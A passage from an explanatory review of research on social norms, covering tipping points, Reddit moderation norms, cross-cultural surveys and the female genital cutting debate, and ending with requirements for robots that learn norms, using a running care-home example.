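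In another variant, the berries were unsafe only for a different group, the Hibbles. By the fourth generation, 44% of the messages still told Glerk children not to eat them, without giving a reason. The reverse was rare. When the original text said that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries, later generations kept treating this as a rule, and some made up a danger to explain it. The rule also became firmer when people imagined advising a newly arrived Glerk instead of a child, although ratings of whether Glerks were allowed to eat the berries did not clearly fall.

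These experiments show that prohibitions can arise this way, but not how often they do. The average rating for "forbidden" began almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale and rose by less than one point. Participants read a single message about an imaginary island, while a real child can ask why or watch somebody eat a berry without harm.

The same process could easily happen in a care home. "Ask before you change the channel, because sudden changes upset Mr Lowe" could become "always ask", and new carers would still be taught the rule after Mr Lowe had moved away. The home would then have an arbitrary norm that nobody had ever wanted. If nobody can give a good explanation of a rule's purpose, an investigator should look for old handover notes. Partington and colleagues add that such rules may be easy to overturn because nobody remembers how to defend them, and that this is dangerous when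 the forgotten purpose still matters.

### Thresholds and tipping points

In Boyd and Richerson's equation, everybody is alike, so the turning point is exactly one half. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), considered people who differ in how many others must act before they join in. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If somebody with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in because everyone else needs to see at least two people act first.

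The two crowds are almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.5 and 49.51. No survey could detect that difference, so anyone who forecasts from thresholds should run the calculation many times with slightly different values and report the range of results. Real people also see only part of the crowd. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter’s threshold model for social tipping* models a population in which some people always act, some never do, and the rest act if enough of their contacts do. When at least about half the population was willing to act at all, the share who ended up acting jumped as the share who always act rose from roughly 15% to 22%. With too few willing people, the final share rose smoothly, without a tipping point.

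Damon Centola and colleagues looked for a tipping point among real people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They put 194 participants into ten online groups. In each round, paired players saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning money if the names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, confederates who made up between 15% and 35% of it began insisting on another. Minorities below about 25% failed, while those that reached that size consistently displaced the old name. (Groups of AI agents can also form and overturn conventions, as a later section describes.)

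The 25% figure is not a constant, and Centola and colleagues expected it to vary with the setting. *The emergence of consensus* reviews models in which even a single committed person can lead a population to a new consensus. Nobody in the naming game cared which name won, whereas real minorities also face people who prefer the old way.

Efferson, Ehret and colleagues (2024), in *Social tipping our way*, tested groups of 12 people. Players repeatedly chose between an old and a new option, with changing partners. Everyone gained by matching their partner, but each player also had a private bonus, x, for choosing the old option, which ranged from 52 to 184. Given the other payoffs, a player did better with the new option once the share of others choosing it exceeded x/200, so thresholds ranged from 26% to 92%. After 15 rounds, when almost every group had settled on the old option, the researchers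 made the new one more profitable for either four or eight players, regardless of what others chose. The groups then played 25 more rounds.

| Players given a reason to switch | Other players choosing the new option in the last round |
|---|---|
| The four most willing | 26% |
| The eight most willing | 80% |
| The four most reluctant | 80% |
| The eight most reluctant | 97% |

The players' thresholds for switching explain most of this. Four converted players make up 36% of each remaining player's 11 partners. If the four most willing are converted, the next player needs 58%, so nobody follows. If the four most reluctant are converted instead, 36% is enough for a player whose threshold is 26%. That player's switch raises the share to 45%, which is enough for the player whose threshold is 39%, and so on through the whole group. Converting the eight most willing should also have stalled, since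 the share was 73% and the next player needed 76%, but most of the others switched anyway.

Reluctant people are harder to convert in practice. In a second experiment with a weaker incentive, choosing the four most reluctant players had less effect, though it still beat choosing the four most willing. Tipping did not always benefit the group, since players earned more on average in groups that stayed divided after the four most willing had switched than in groups that the four most reluctant had tipped. Efferson and colleagues also mention earlier work in which tipping failed completely because the behaviour had become a mark of group identity.

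### Schools in New Jersey and husbands in Riyadh

Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow tried to change norms by public example in *Changing Climates of Conflict* (2016), an experiment in 56 New Jersey middle schools with 24,191 students. In half the schools, chosen at random, a group of 20 to 32 students met regularly to identify common conflicts and campaign against them, for example with posters. Over the year, these schools had 30% fewer disciplinary reports of student conflict than the others.

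The effect was stronger when the group included more "social referents", the students whom schoolmates most often named as people they spent time with. The researchers had picked the campaigners at random from a list of eligible students, so the number of referents in each group depended partly on chance. This makes it less likely that the more peaceful schools had simply put forward more popular students. But the staff who wrote the disciplinary reports knew whether their school had a programme, which may have influenced what they reported.

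The campaigners were a small minority in schools that averaged about 430 students. This does not necessarily contradict Centola and colleagues, because conflict in a school can fall somewhat without everyone switching from one convention to another. Many students may also have already disliked the conflict and only needed to see that others did too.

For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 for sessions of 30 in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The men in each session came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though accurate guesses earned money.

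Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true number. At the end, each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching service. About 32% of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23% of the uninformed men. The increase came from those who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men. Among uninformed men, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% said their wives had interviewed for one. These figures were 10 and 5 percentage points higher among informed men. Slightly more wives of informed men had jobs outside the home, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

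The men might have been telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. To test this, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men nationally and had half of them say only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Only some lists included the statement about women's work. Comparing the average counts for lists with and without it gave an estimate of 80% support, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives were nearly right about others' views, while those who rarely did were badly wrong.

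The same information also changed women's choices. A survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The share choosing the malls was 33% among women who had first read about the 82%, and 18% among the others. The share who turned up was 26%, compared with 15%.

The researchers did not ask the men in Riyadh for their own opinions again, so some of the men may have changed their minds about women's work as well as about what their neighbours think. Agreeing that women should be "allowed" to work is also a fairly weak commitment. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found much the same underestimation among students at a Riyadh university, but markedly different patterns for opinions on how mothers' jobs affect the family. People who misjudge others' opinions on one question may therefore not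 misjudge opinions on related questions in the same way.

### The dispute over female genital cutting

Female genital cutting is the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. The most severe form, infibulation, leaves only a small opening. Cutting has no known health benefits and can cause lasting illness or death. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argued that it persists because families believe an uncut daughter will not find a husband. He based the argument on Chinese footbinding, which had lasted about a thousand years. An imperial ban in 1665 failed, but in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area, the share of females with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919.

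Mackie credits the change largely to associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families had joined, their children could marry one another, and members were better off than if they had all kept the custom. As membership grew, everyone else would eventually be better off stopping too. Telling people about the harm made both of these points easier to reach, and telling them the rest of the world did not bind feet showed there was an alternative.

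A simple version of the theory makes a testable prediction. Suppose that marriage is worth b to a family and cutting costs it c, and that marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share x of families cut their daughters, and families meet at random, a family that cuts can expect xb − c and one that does not can expect (1 − x)b. These are equal when

x = (b + c) / (2b)

With b = 10 and c = 4, the tipping point is 70%. Above that rate, families do better by cutting and the practice spreads to everybody, while below it the practice disappears. A community should therefore end up with a cutting rate near 0% or 100%. If everyone cuts, each family gets 6, and a family that stops alone gets 0, although they would all get 10 if they stopped together.

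In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, published in *Science* in 2015 under another title, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They avoided asking parents, who might hide the practice. Families there put henna on a young girl's feet only when she is cut, and traces remain on her toenails for weeks, so the team photographed the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school. Doctors also asked the girls whether they had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

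One community had a cutting rate of 100%. All the others had intermediate rates, with no gap separating communities that cut from communities that did not. The researchers considered whether a community might contain two separate marriage pools, each with its own norm, but even a model in which families sorted themselves into such pools predicted rates near 0% or 100%. They also tested how strongly 2,260 adults associated drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single peak near the middle.

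This is strong evidence against the simple trap, in which every family cuts because every other family does. It is weaker evidence against social influence in general, because the simple model gives every family the same costs and benefits. Suppose 30% of a community cut for religious reasons whatever others do, 30% never cut, and 40% do what most people do. The community's cutting rate could settle at either 30% or 70%. If these proportions varied from place to place, cutting rates might vary as smoothly across communities as they do in Gezira, even though many families were following their neighbours. Efferson and colleagues accept that coordination matters to some families. In every community, some of the adults they surveyed said their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice, and others said their families would not.

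Other replies question whether the Sudanese study looked for the right kind of pressure. *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting* (Wander and Shell-Duncan, 2020) describes the theory in terms of the social costs for uncut women, which could include more than losing a husband. The Orchid Project, which campaigns against cutting, welcomed a later study as proof that the practice is a norm, because cutting was tied to how common it was in a family's ethnic group. But it objected that an ethnic group is not the same as the people whose opinions a family considers. Gezira also may not represent other places. In Colby College's interview *Beyond the Tipping Point*, a researcher says that rates in Burkina Faso are still very high in some communities but have fallen a lot in others.

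The dispute matters because development agencies spend millions on public declarations, where families announce that they will stop. Mackie was pleased to report that villagers in Senegal had invented such pledges without hearing of his theory, and that the idea was spreading to other villages. Sonja Vogt, one of the leaders of the Sudanese study, warned in a University of Zurich news item that a declaration may only gather the families who already wanted to stop. That would be like converting the four most willing players in the later experiment, which hardly affected anyone else. An agency could check by recording families' intentions before a declaration and then tracking those who stayed away. It could also use a vignette like the one about Marta to find out beforehand whether families' choices depend on their neighbours.

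### Influence, resemblance or a shared cause

People who know one another may change in the same way without influencing one another. They tend to associate with others who already resemble them, which sociologists call homophily, and they react to the same events. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of handshaking, which suddenly became inappropriate when Covid-19 broke out. Friends and strangers alike stopped at about the same time. Shared events also make it hard to explain the end of footbinding. The pledges came amid foreign pressure and a revolution whose government banned the practice in 1912, so the speed of the change does not prove that the pledges pushed the norm past a tipping point.

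For the decline in asking at the care home, the explanations leave different traces.

| Explanation | What happened | What the investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Carers copied shift partners who did not ask | Carers stop after being put with such a partner, even if the manager assigned partners by lot |
| Resemblance | Carers who did not ask chose to work together | They had already stopped before they shared shifts |
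| Shared cause | The home bought a second television | Carers on every shift stop at about the same time, whoever they work with |

A single survey cannot distinguish these three explanations, because under any of them carers who do not ask can end up working together. Repeated surveys are better at separating them. *Peer influence in adolescent drinking behavior* pools 26 articles based on surveys in which school students reported their drinking and named their friends. The statistical models in these articles estimate separately whether students start to drink like their friends and whether they choose friends who drink as they do. Eight of the articles use data from one project and five from another, so there is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. An unmeasured shared cause, such as a new shop selling alcohol to teenagers, can also look like influence in these models. One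 safeguard is to run the same analysis on something that friends cannot pass on, such as height. If height appears to spread, the method is detecting something other than influence.

Random assignment gives more convincing evidence. If chance decides who works or lives together, a preference for similar people cannot explain why partners become more alike, though a shared cause still can if they work on the same ward. In the New Jersey schools, campaigners were chosen by lot, so students whose friends became campaigners can be compared with students whose friends were equally eligible but not chosen. Both groups chose similar friends and attended the same school, so a difference in their later behaviour points to influence.

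Giving information to randomly chosen men, as in Riyadh, shows that a man's belief about others affects what he does, but not that the change would spread from him to his neighbours. To test that, the researchers would have to choose some neighbourhoods at random, inform half of the men in each, and see whether the other half changed more than men in neighbourhoods where nobody had been informed.

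The care home's manager could use the rota to test whether carers learn from colleagues to ask before changing the channel. Suppose she randomly pairs 20 carers with colleagues who always ask and another 20 with colleagues who never do, borrowing staff from sister homes to make up the numbers. After a month, 15 of the first 20 ask, compared with 9 of the second 20. Even if the pairing had no effect, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in ten. She would need to repeat the trial in more homes, preferably ones that don't plan to buy a second television, since that could also change how often carers ask.

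## Mapping where a norm applies

Borrowing carers from sister homes would help the manager only if those homes have the same rule about the television. They may not, and even in her own home the rule stops applying at six o'clock, when the news goes on. Norms can vary between societies, between groups that live side by side, and between settings and roles within one group. The best-known surveys compare societies, but one of the largest found much more variation between settings than between societies.

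### Strict and permissive societies

In 1968 the anthropologist Pertti Pelto compared the strength of norms in 21 traditional societies. The Hutterites, a Christian farming community, were among the strictest, and the !Kung of southern Africa were among the most permissive. Yet Wiessner found criticism in more than half of the conversations she analysed among the Ju/'hoansi, a !Kung people, so people in a permissive society evidently still object to some behaviour.

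In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Gelfand, Raver and colleagues (2011) extended the comparison to modern nations. They call a culture "tight" if it has many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if its norms are weak and it is more tolerant of people who break them. Between 2000 and 2003, they surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations, about half of them students. Participants rated their agreement with six statements about their country, such as that people almost always comply with its norms. Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan and averaged 6.5. The United States scored 5.1, the United Kingdom 6.9, Japan 8.6 and Norway 9.5.

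Participants also rated how appropriate 12 behaviours, including eating, singing and flirting, would be in 15 settings, including a bank, a bus and a funeral. In nations with higher tightness scores, people tended to find fewer of these 180 combinations appropriate (a correlation of 0.55). One sentence in the paper mistakenly states the reverse. A country's tightness score does not show which behaviours its people find inappropriate.

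Gelfand and colleagues think that strict norms develop where people have had to coordinate to survive threats such as invasion, hunger and disease. With national wealth held constant, the tightness of a nation's norms was correlated with natural disasters (0.47) and with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0.41). The correlation with population density in the year 1500 was much higher, at 0.77. If all 33 nations were included, a correlation that high would normally have a p-value far below the reported 0.01, so the two figures are consistent only if about 11 nations had usable data. The researchers also accept that causes probably run in both directions.

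### Responses to violations in 57 countries

A strict society may not enforce its norms the way a newcomer expects. For *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021) asked 22,863 people about metanorms, the norms for responding to norm violations. Participants rated the behaviour in ten scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios included somebody depleting a shared resource, singing in a library and listening to headphones at a funeral. Participants then rated four responses to the behaviour: making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding them in future, and doing nothing.

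In nearly every country, the worse people thought a norm violation was, the more appropriate they found it to respond with a remark, gossip or avoidance. Doing nothing had the highest average rating in 31 countries, and an angry remark had the highest in the other 26. Across all countries, the average ratings were 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for an angry remark, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for avoidance. Most of the violations were minor, and support for doing nothing fell as violations became more serious.

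Countries differ in which responses to norm violations they accept, so they do not simply divide into punitive and lenient ones. Where people found physical confrontation more acceptable, they also tended to find avoidance more acceptable, but gossip less so. Physical confrontation was less acceptable in countries with higher median incomes (a correlation of −0.67), while gossip was more acceptable (0.58). Part of this contrast comes from the method. The researchers shifted each person's ratings so that everyone had the same average, so a high rating for one response had to be offset by lower ratings for others. They found much the same pattern after adjusting the ratings in another way.

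Eriksson and colleagues suggest that gossip may replace harsher sanctions as countries grow richer, and that gossip is riskier in close-knit societies because the listener is more likely to be the offender's friend. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Participants also reported using each sanction more often in countries that approved of it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60.

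This variation affects how easily a newcomer can learn the other norms. Suppose staff in one care home tell a new carer directly that she should have asked about the television, while staff in another complain only to one another. She would learn the norm more slowly in the second home, even if it was stricter there. Tightness would not help predict which kind of home she had joined, because it was almost uncorrelated with the acceptability of an angry remark (−0.05).

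### A hundred communities on one website

Groups can also keep different norms while sharing a space and many members. Reddit is a website divided into forums called subreddits, where volunteer moderators can remove comments. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (2018), Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues collected 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 leading subreddits over ten months. They sorted the norms behind the removals into "macro" norms shared by most of Reddit, "meso" norms shared by certain groups of subreddits, and "micro" norms specific to single, rather unusual subreddits.

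Comparing removals directly across subreddits would be hard, because a comment usually appears in only one. The researchers therefore trained a program for each of 100 subreddits to predict whether its moderators would remove a comment. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) explains that a comment counted as breaking a macro norm if at least 85 of the 100 programs predicted its removal. The researchers then grouped these comments by topic and read them to work out what was wrong with them. They identified eight macro norms, including rules against racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks, pornographic links and abuse of moderators.

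Another of the eight concerns opposing political views about Donald Trump. Many communities may share a low tolerance for dissent on this subject, but what counts as dissent depends on the subreddit. A user who learned the approved opinion in one subreddit and repeated it in another could have the comment removed. Both subreddits may enforce "don't contradict the group" while only one enforces "don't criticise the president", so how widely a norm is shared depends on how broadly one describes it.

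The method shows what moderators enforce, which may differ from what other members expect. It also relies on predictions about comments taken out of their conversations. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) criticises the data for providing so little context, since the same remark can be an insult or a joke between friends depending on the conversation. The results also depend on the cut-off of 85, as a lower one would have made more norms look universal.

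Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, studied 100,000 subreddits and found a similar mixture in their written rules, which depended on the individual community but also had features in common across the site. A study that checks only for breaches of the shared rules will miss violations of local ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) looked for breaches of the eight macro norms on 97 subreddits and acknowledges that it did not count comments that broke only local rules.

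### Why contact does not erase the differences

Groups often keep different norms despite frequent contact. Reddit users can move between communities with a click, and the BaYaka and Bandongo villagers in Congo trade and work together while keeping different rules about sharing. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) presents a model to explain why such differences often persist, and why groups with different norms also tend to dress or speak differently.

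The model starts with a coordination game in which each person follows one of two customs and meets a partner from the same group. Both get 1 + δ if their customs match and 1 if they don't. For example, two carers who both ask about the television might have a smoother shift than a pair who disagree about it. Neither custom is better in itself, but the more common one does better because its followers match more often.

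The second assumption is that people copy whoever does well. If a home's carers meet at random, the share who ask first changes roughly as in Boyd and Richerson's equation for copying the majority, with δ in place of D. In this model, the majority gains followers because its members find it easier to get along, even if nobody prefers to copy the majority.

Suppose that staff move between homes, and that asking is common in one home and rare in the other. Swapping staff pulls the two shares together, while imitation pushes them apart. With δ at 0.2 and 2% of the staff swapping homes each round, the shares would settle at nearly 90% and just over 10%. If more than about 3% swapped, one custom would eventually take over both homes. So differences can last with some contact but not with a lot, unless people can choose whom they deal with.

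People can't see a stranger's customs, but they can notice markers such as clothes or an accent. Efferson and Lalive, in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*, use simple counts to show how mixing two groups makes a marker informative. Suppose two homes have 100 carers each. In one, 90% ask first and 90% wear blue lanyards. In the other, 10% ask first and 10% wear blue. Carers without blue lanyards wear green ones. Within each home, lanyard colour doesn't help predict whether a carer asks. If the two homes merge, the 200 carers are divided as follows:

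| | Asks first | Does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Blue lanyard | 82 | 18 |
| Green lanyard | 18 | 82 |

Someone who knows only that a carer wears blue can now guess correctly 82% of the time. In the model, a low rate of migration has the same effect on a smaller scale.

McElreath and colleagues assume that people prefer partners who share their marker. They write e for the chance that a person meets somebody at random instead, and R for the correlation between marker and custom. The advantage of the common custom is then multiplied by

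1 − (1 − e)R²

In the merged home, R is 0.64. If e is 0.25, the multiplier is about 0.69, so carers with the less common custom lose about 30% less than they would if everyone mixed at random. If e were 0 and R were 1, they would lose nothing, and the two customs could coexist in one building indefinitely.

Markers and customs then reinforce each other. A carer with the usual combination of lanyard and custom meets more people like herself, does better, and attracts imitators, which strengthens the correlation. The correlation weakens when people learn the custom from one person and the marker from another. In one simulation, one custom started at 55% in one group and 45% in the other, and the same marker was most common in both. The groups still ended up with opposite customs and different markers. Across the simulations, lasting differences in markers never appeared without lasting differences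 in behaviour.

McElreath and colleagues point out that a marker is an unreliable way to find people who will do one favours, because a selfish person could wear it and collect favours without returning any. In a coordination problem, there is no such gain from lying about one's custom, because the lie only produces a mismatch. Markers can also help with rules that require a sacrifice if the group punishes violations, because enough punishment leaves people better off following whatever rule the group enforces. Punishment can sustain a very wide range of rules, even one that benefits nobody.

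The model shows that this process could produce marked groups, but not that it did so in any particular place. It predicts that markers should be most closely tied to norms near the borders between groups, where people are most likely to guess wrong. Data from the Baringo district of Kenya fit this prediction, but McElreath and colleagues consider them inadequate to test it. In the Congo villages, unlike in the model, people regularly deal with members of the other group. They can use a marker to decide which rules to follow with a person, as well as whom to avoid.

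### The same act in different settings

In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about the appropriateness of 15 behaviours in ten situations, using a six-point scale. They conclude that norms vary "far more across situations than across societies". Someone who moves abroad can therefore often judge correctly whether an everyday act is acceptable by remembering how people treated it in the same setting at home.

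Some objections depend on the setting more than others. When the researchers asked why somebody might disapprove of each act, people in different societies largely agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the cinema makes little sense. Only 9% of the variation in how vulgar an act seemed depended on the setting, and the behaviour itself accounted for the rest. The share that depended on the setting was 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lack of sense. A newcomer can probably apply a rule against swearing in a new setting more safely than a rule about noise.

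The differences between societies were smaller but systematic. Eriksson and colleagues scored each society on how much its members prioritise care, fairness and liberty over loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ranged from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each extra point was associated with ratings that were 0.28 higher on average. The predicted gap between the two extremes is about 0.9 of a point on the six-point scale. However, the societies that were more permissive overall were relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour, so a single scale from strict to permissive misses some of the differences between them.

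The survey also included many of the questions Gelfand and colleagues had asked 20 years earlier. In the 22 societies of the main comparison, the ratings had changed little, but the changes were consistent across societies. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 (by 0.56 on average) and listening to headphones in 21 (by 0.48). Flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most.

How much settings seem to matter compared with societies depends partly on which settings a survey includes. A survey that covers both a funeral and a party is bound to show large differences between settings. If the researchers had asked only about a bus, a pavement and a park, settings would probably have seemed to matter less compared with societies.

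Suppose we compare norms in two care homes but ignore the settings in which they apply. Staff in each home rate, from 0 to 10, how acceptable it is for a carer to put the radio on.

| | Craft afternoon | Mealtime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Home B | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Both homes average 5, so comparing the averages would show no difference and would suggest that nobody has strong feelings about the radio. Subtracting 5 from each of the four ratings and squaring the results gives 9, 9, 4 and 4, which add up to 26. If each rating equalled the average for its setting, the total would be 4 × 2.5², or 25. The setting therefore explains 25/26 of the variation, or 96%, and the home by itself explains none.

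The remaining 4% arises because Home A separates the two settings more sharply than Home B does. A carer who knew only the average of 5 would be wrong by 3 points in Home A and 2 in Home B. A carer who moved from Home A to Home B and assumed the ratings for each setting were the same would be wrong by only 1 point.

But a setting's ratings do not always carry over so well from one home to another. Suppose Home B eats to music and does crafts in silence, so its ratings are 3 for the craft afternoon and 7 for mealtimes. The homes still average 5 each, and the squares still add up to 26, but the setting now explains only 4% of the variation. The other 96% depends on the combination of home and setting. A carer from Home A would be wrong by 5 points in both settings. Neither the home averages nor the setting averages would reveal this, so an investigator has to look at the whole table.

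A person's role can reverse a rule in the same way. Residents might welcome the radio at mealtimes if one of them turned it on, but resent it if a visitor did. Eriksson and colleagues included some questions about who was acting, such as a man or a woman, but left the answers for a later report. Even three roles, two settings and ten acts would require 60 ratings from each care home, so the manager could give each person a random selection, as Eriksson and colleagues did.

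### Errors in comparing groups

Nationality is a convenient but poor stand-in for a person's norms. In Gelfand and colleagues' data, differences between nations accounted for only 13% of the variation in individual answers about tightness, and 31% for the ratings of behaviour in different places. The national averages were reliable because each combined answers from about 200 people, but they are poor predictors of one person's answers. If we compared a random person from a country whose tightness is one standard deviation above average with a random person from an average country, the first would describe their country as stricter only about 61% of the time, assuming answers follow a bell curve, compared with 50% by chance. A care home that adjusted its manner to each resident's nationality would often get it wrong, and researchers who test AI models across cultures can make the same mistake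 by treating a country's average as the view of everyone who lives there.

A difference between nations also has many possible explanations. Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues (2023) surveyed 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China for *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions*. The Chinese participants judged uncivil people more harshly than the British ones and reported doing more to correct them. The researchers attribute this to collectivism, but China and Britain also differ in wealth, politics and crowding, and three countries are far too few to separate these influences. The collectivism explanation would be more convincing if, within each country, more collectivist people also reacted more strongly.

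The people in a survey may not resemble the rest of their country. Gelfand and colleagues' British sample came from Brighton. Their French score is based on 111 people in Paris and Cergy, two-thirds of them students, who had ties to English-speaking institutions and answered in English. The 2021 study of metanorms found that students and non-students in the same country gave similar answers, as did people in different cities. But the researchers collected their data in urban places with universities, so they could not tell whether farmers would have agreed. A survey of a care home would have the same problem if it covered only the day shift because those staff were easier to reach.

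Societies also share ancestors, languages and laws, so they do not provide independent evidence. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.5 between crowding and strictness in 30 countries. If the countries were independent, a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. But suppose the 30 countries form six families of five, and each family inherited both its crowding and its strictness from one parent society. The researcher then has only six observations, and a correlation at least that strong would occur by chance about three times in ten. Real countries fall somewhere between these two cases. Gelfand and colleagues, for example, list Austria, the former East Germany and the former West Germany separately. Eriksson and colleagues' 2025 study allowed for the resemblance between societies that are close in geography or language, and its main results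 held. Care homes owned by one company and trained from one manual are not independent observations either.

Finally, a question can mean different things in different places even after careful translation. Someone asked whether their country has "many" norms needs something to compare it with, and people who have lived only there may have little. People in some populations also tend to choose the ends of a scale or agree with any statement in a survey. Gelfand and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting each person's average answer, but that doesn't help when people understood a question differently. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether their questions about moral priorities worked the same way everywhere. The answers were related to each other in a similar pattern across societies, but people in certain societies gave higher or lower answers to some questions than their overall priorities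 would predict, so the researchers advise caution in comparing scores.

The care homes could run into this problem even with a simple question such as "Do you ask before changing the channel?" Staff in one home may take it to mean asking the residents, while staff in the other may take it to mean asking the nurse in charge. One remedy is to give staff in both homes the same short story, in which a carer asks the nurse but none of the residents, and have them rate whether she asked. If the two homes' ratings differ, the investigator should rewrite the question before comparing any answers.

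## Turning the findings into requirements for an agent

Once staff in both homes understand "asking" in the same way, the manager can compare their answers. Before a robot can use those answers, somebody has to decide what it should store about each norm, how it will recognize that a norm applies, and how it can learn new ones. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, derive a list of requirements from how people handle norms. They define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This is close to Bicchieri's definition, except that she allows a norm to exist even when nobody follows it.

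### What the agent has to store

The table sets their requirements beside some of the human evidence.

| Requirement | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Distinguish required, allowed and forbidden acts | Young children object when a puppet plays a game wrongly, and learners tend to assume that whatever nobody has forbidden is allowed |
| Activate norms by context | In 90 societies, judgements of everyday acts varied far more between situations than between societies |
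| Estimate how many people comply | The Hadza's contributions to a common pool followed the average in their current camp |
| Grade how strongly the community demands compliance | Krupka and Weber's participants gave choices average ratings all the way from −0.90 to 0.93 |
| Settle conflicts by comparing the strength of the norms | Some Ju/'hoansi held back criticism they thought fair, out of loyalty to a relative |
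| Organize norms around a core | Informants name some rules early and often, and others late or never |
| Learn from instruction, behaviour, its consequences, and approval or disapproval | Bandongo adults mostly recalled instruction, and BaYaka adults observation |

There is little evidence on how people handle conflicts between norms or how they organize them. The Ju/'hoansi example shows that people weigh one obligation against another, but not that they do it by comparing how strong the obligations are. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how people organize norms. In their preliminary research, people who saw a picture of a scene named the most widely shared norms first.

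In the same research, people stated what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. A robot also needs rules that apply everywhere, such as not hitting anyone. People seldom list such rules, so the 95% figure probably exaggerates how specific norms are.

Malle and colleagues represent a norm's strength on a single scale, where 0 means forbidden, 0.5 optional and 1 required. English has expressions for the points in between, such as "frowned upon", and people largely agreed on how to order them. They also mention a proposal to show how widespread a norm is by putting a confidence interval around the number. But suppose half of the staff think a carer must knock before entering a sleeping resident's bedroom, and the other half think she must not, because knocking wakes people. The average is 0.5, or "optional",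 although none of the staff think knocking is optional. The robot could tell from a wide interval that something was wrong, but the interval would also be wide if the investigator had asked only three people, so it is safer to store the individual answers.

A robot can also make mistakes by comparing the strengths of conflicting norms. Suppose asking Mrs Hall before changing the channel is rated 0.8, waking a sleeping resident is rated 0.1, and Mrs Hall is asleep. The rule against waking her is stronger because its rating is further from the neutral point of 0.5 (by 0.4, compared with 0.3), so the robot might conclude that it should change the channel without asking. But it could leave the television alone and break neither rule. The robot should look for an option like this before it compares strengths.

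### Recognizing the situation and learning the rule

A robot could classify the whole situation, such as "afternoon television in the common room", and then retrieve the norms for it. Or each feature of the situation could activate its own norms, so that the remote control brings up one rule and a sleeping resident another. Malle and colleagues leave open which method people use. The second method copes better with situations that no designer has named, but the features cannot all work separately, because the exception for the six o'clock news depends on both the time and the programme. Comparing every possible action with every known norm would take far too much computation. Malle and colleagues suggest checking a goal against the short list of things the context requires, and asking a person if nothing on the list matches.

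In 2019 they thought that artificial agents could not yet recognize the relations that define a context, such as who is doing what in which role. Language models have since made part of this easier. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a 2016 problem about a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but put lost phones aside. Researchers expected such common sense to be hard to specify, but a language model can already identify which of the two objects probably has an owner. This general knowledge does not include the exception that one care home makes for the news.

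To learn a local rule, the robot needs evidence that separates norms from preferences. Malle and colleagues use the example of a hot day at the beach, where many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. An observer could tell because people queue in much the same way, each would rather be served at once, and waiting benefits others. By the same reasoning, a carer who interrupts her work to ask half a dozen residents about the television is probably following a norm. Disapproval is even clearer evidence, but it is rare where nearly everybody complies. Praise is rare everywhere, because people mostly reserve it for those who do more than a norm requires.

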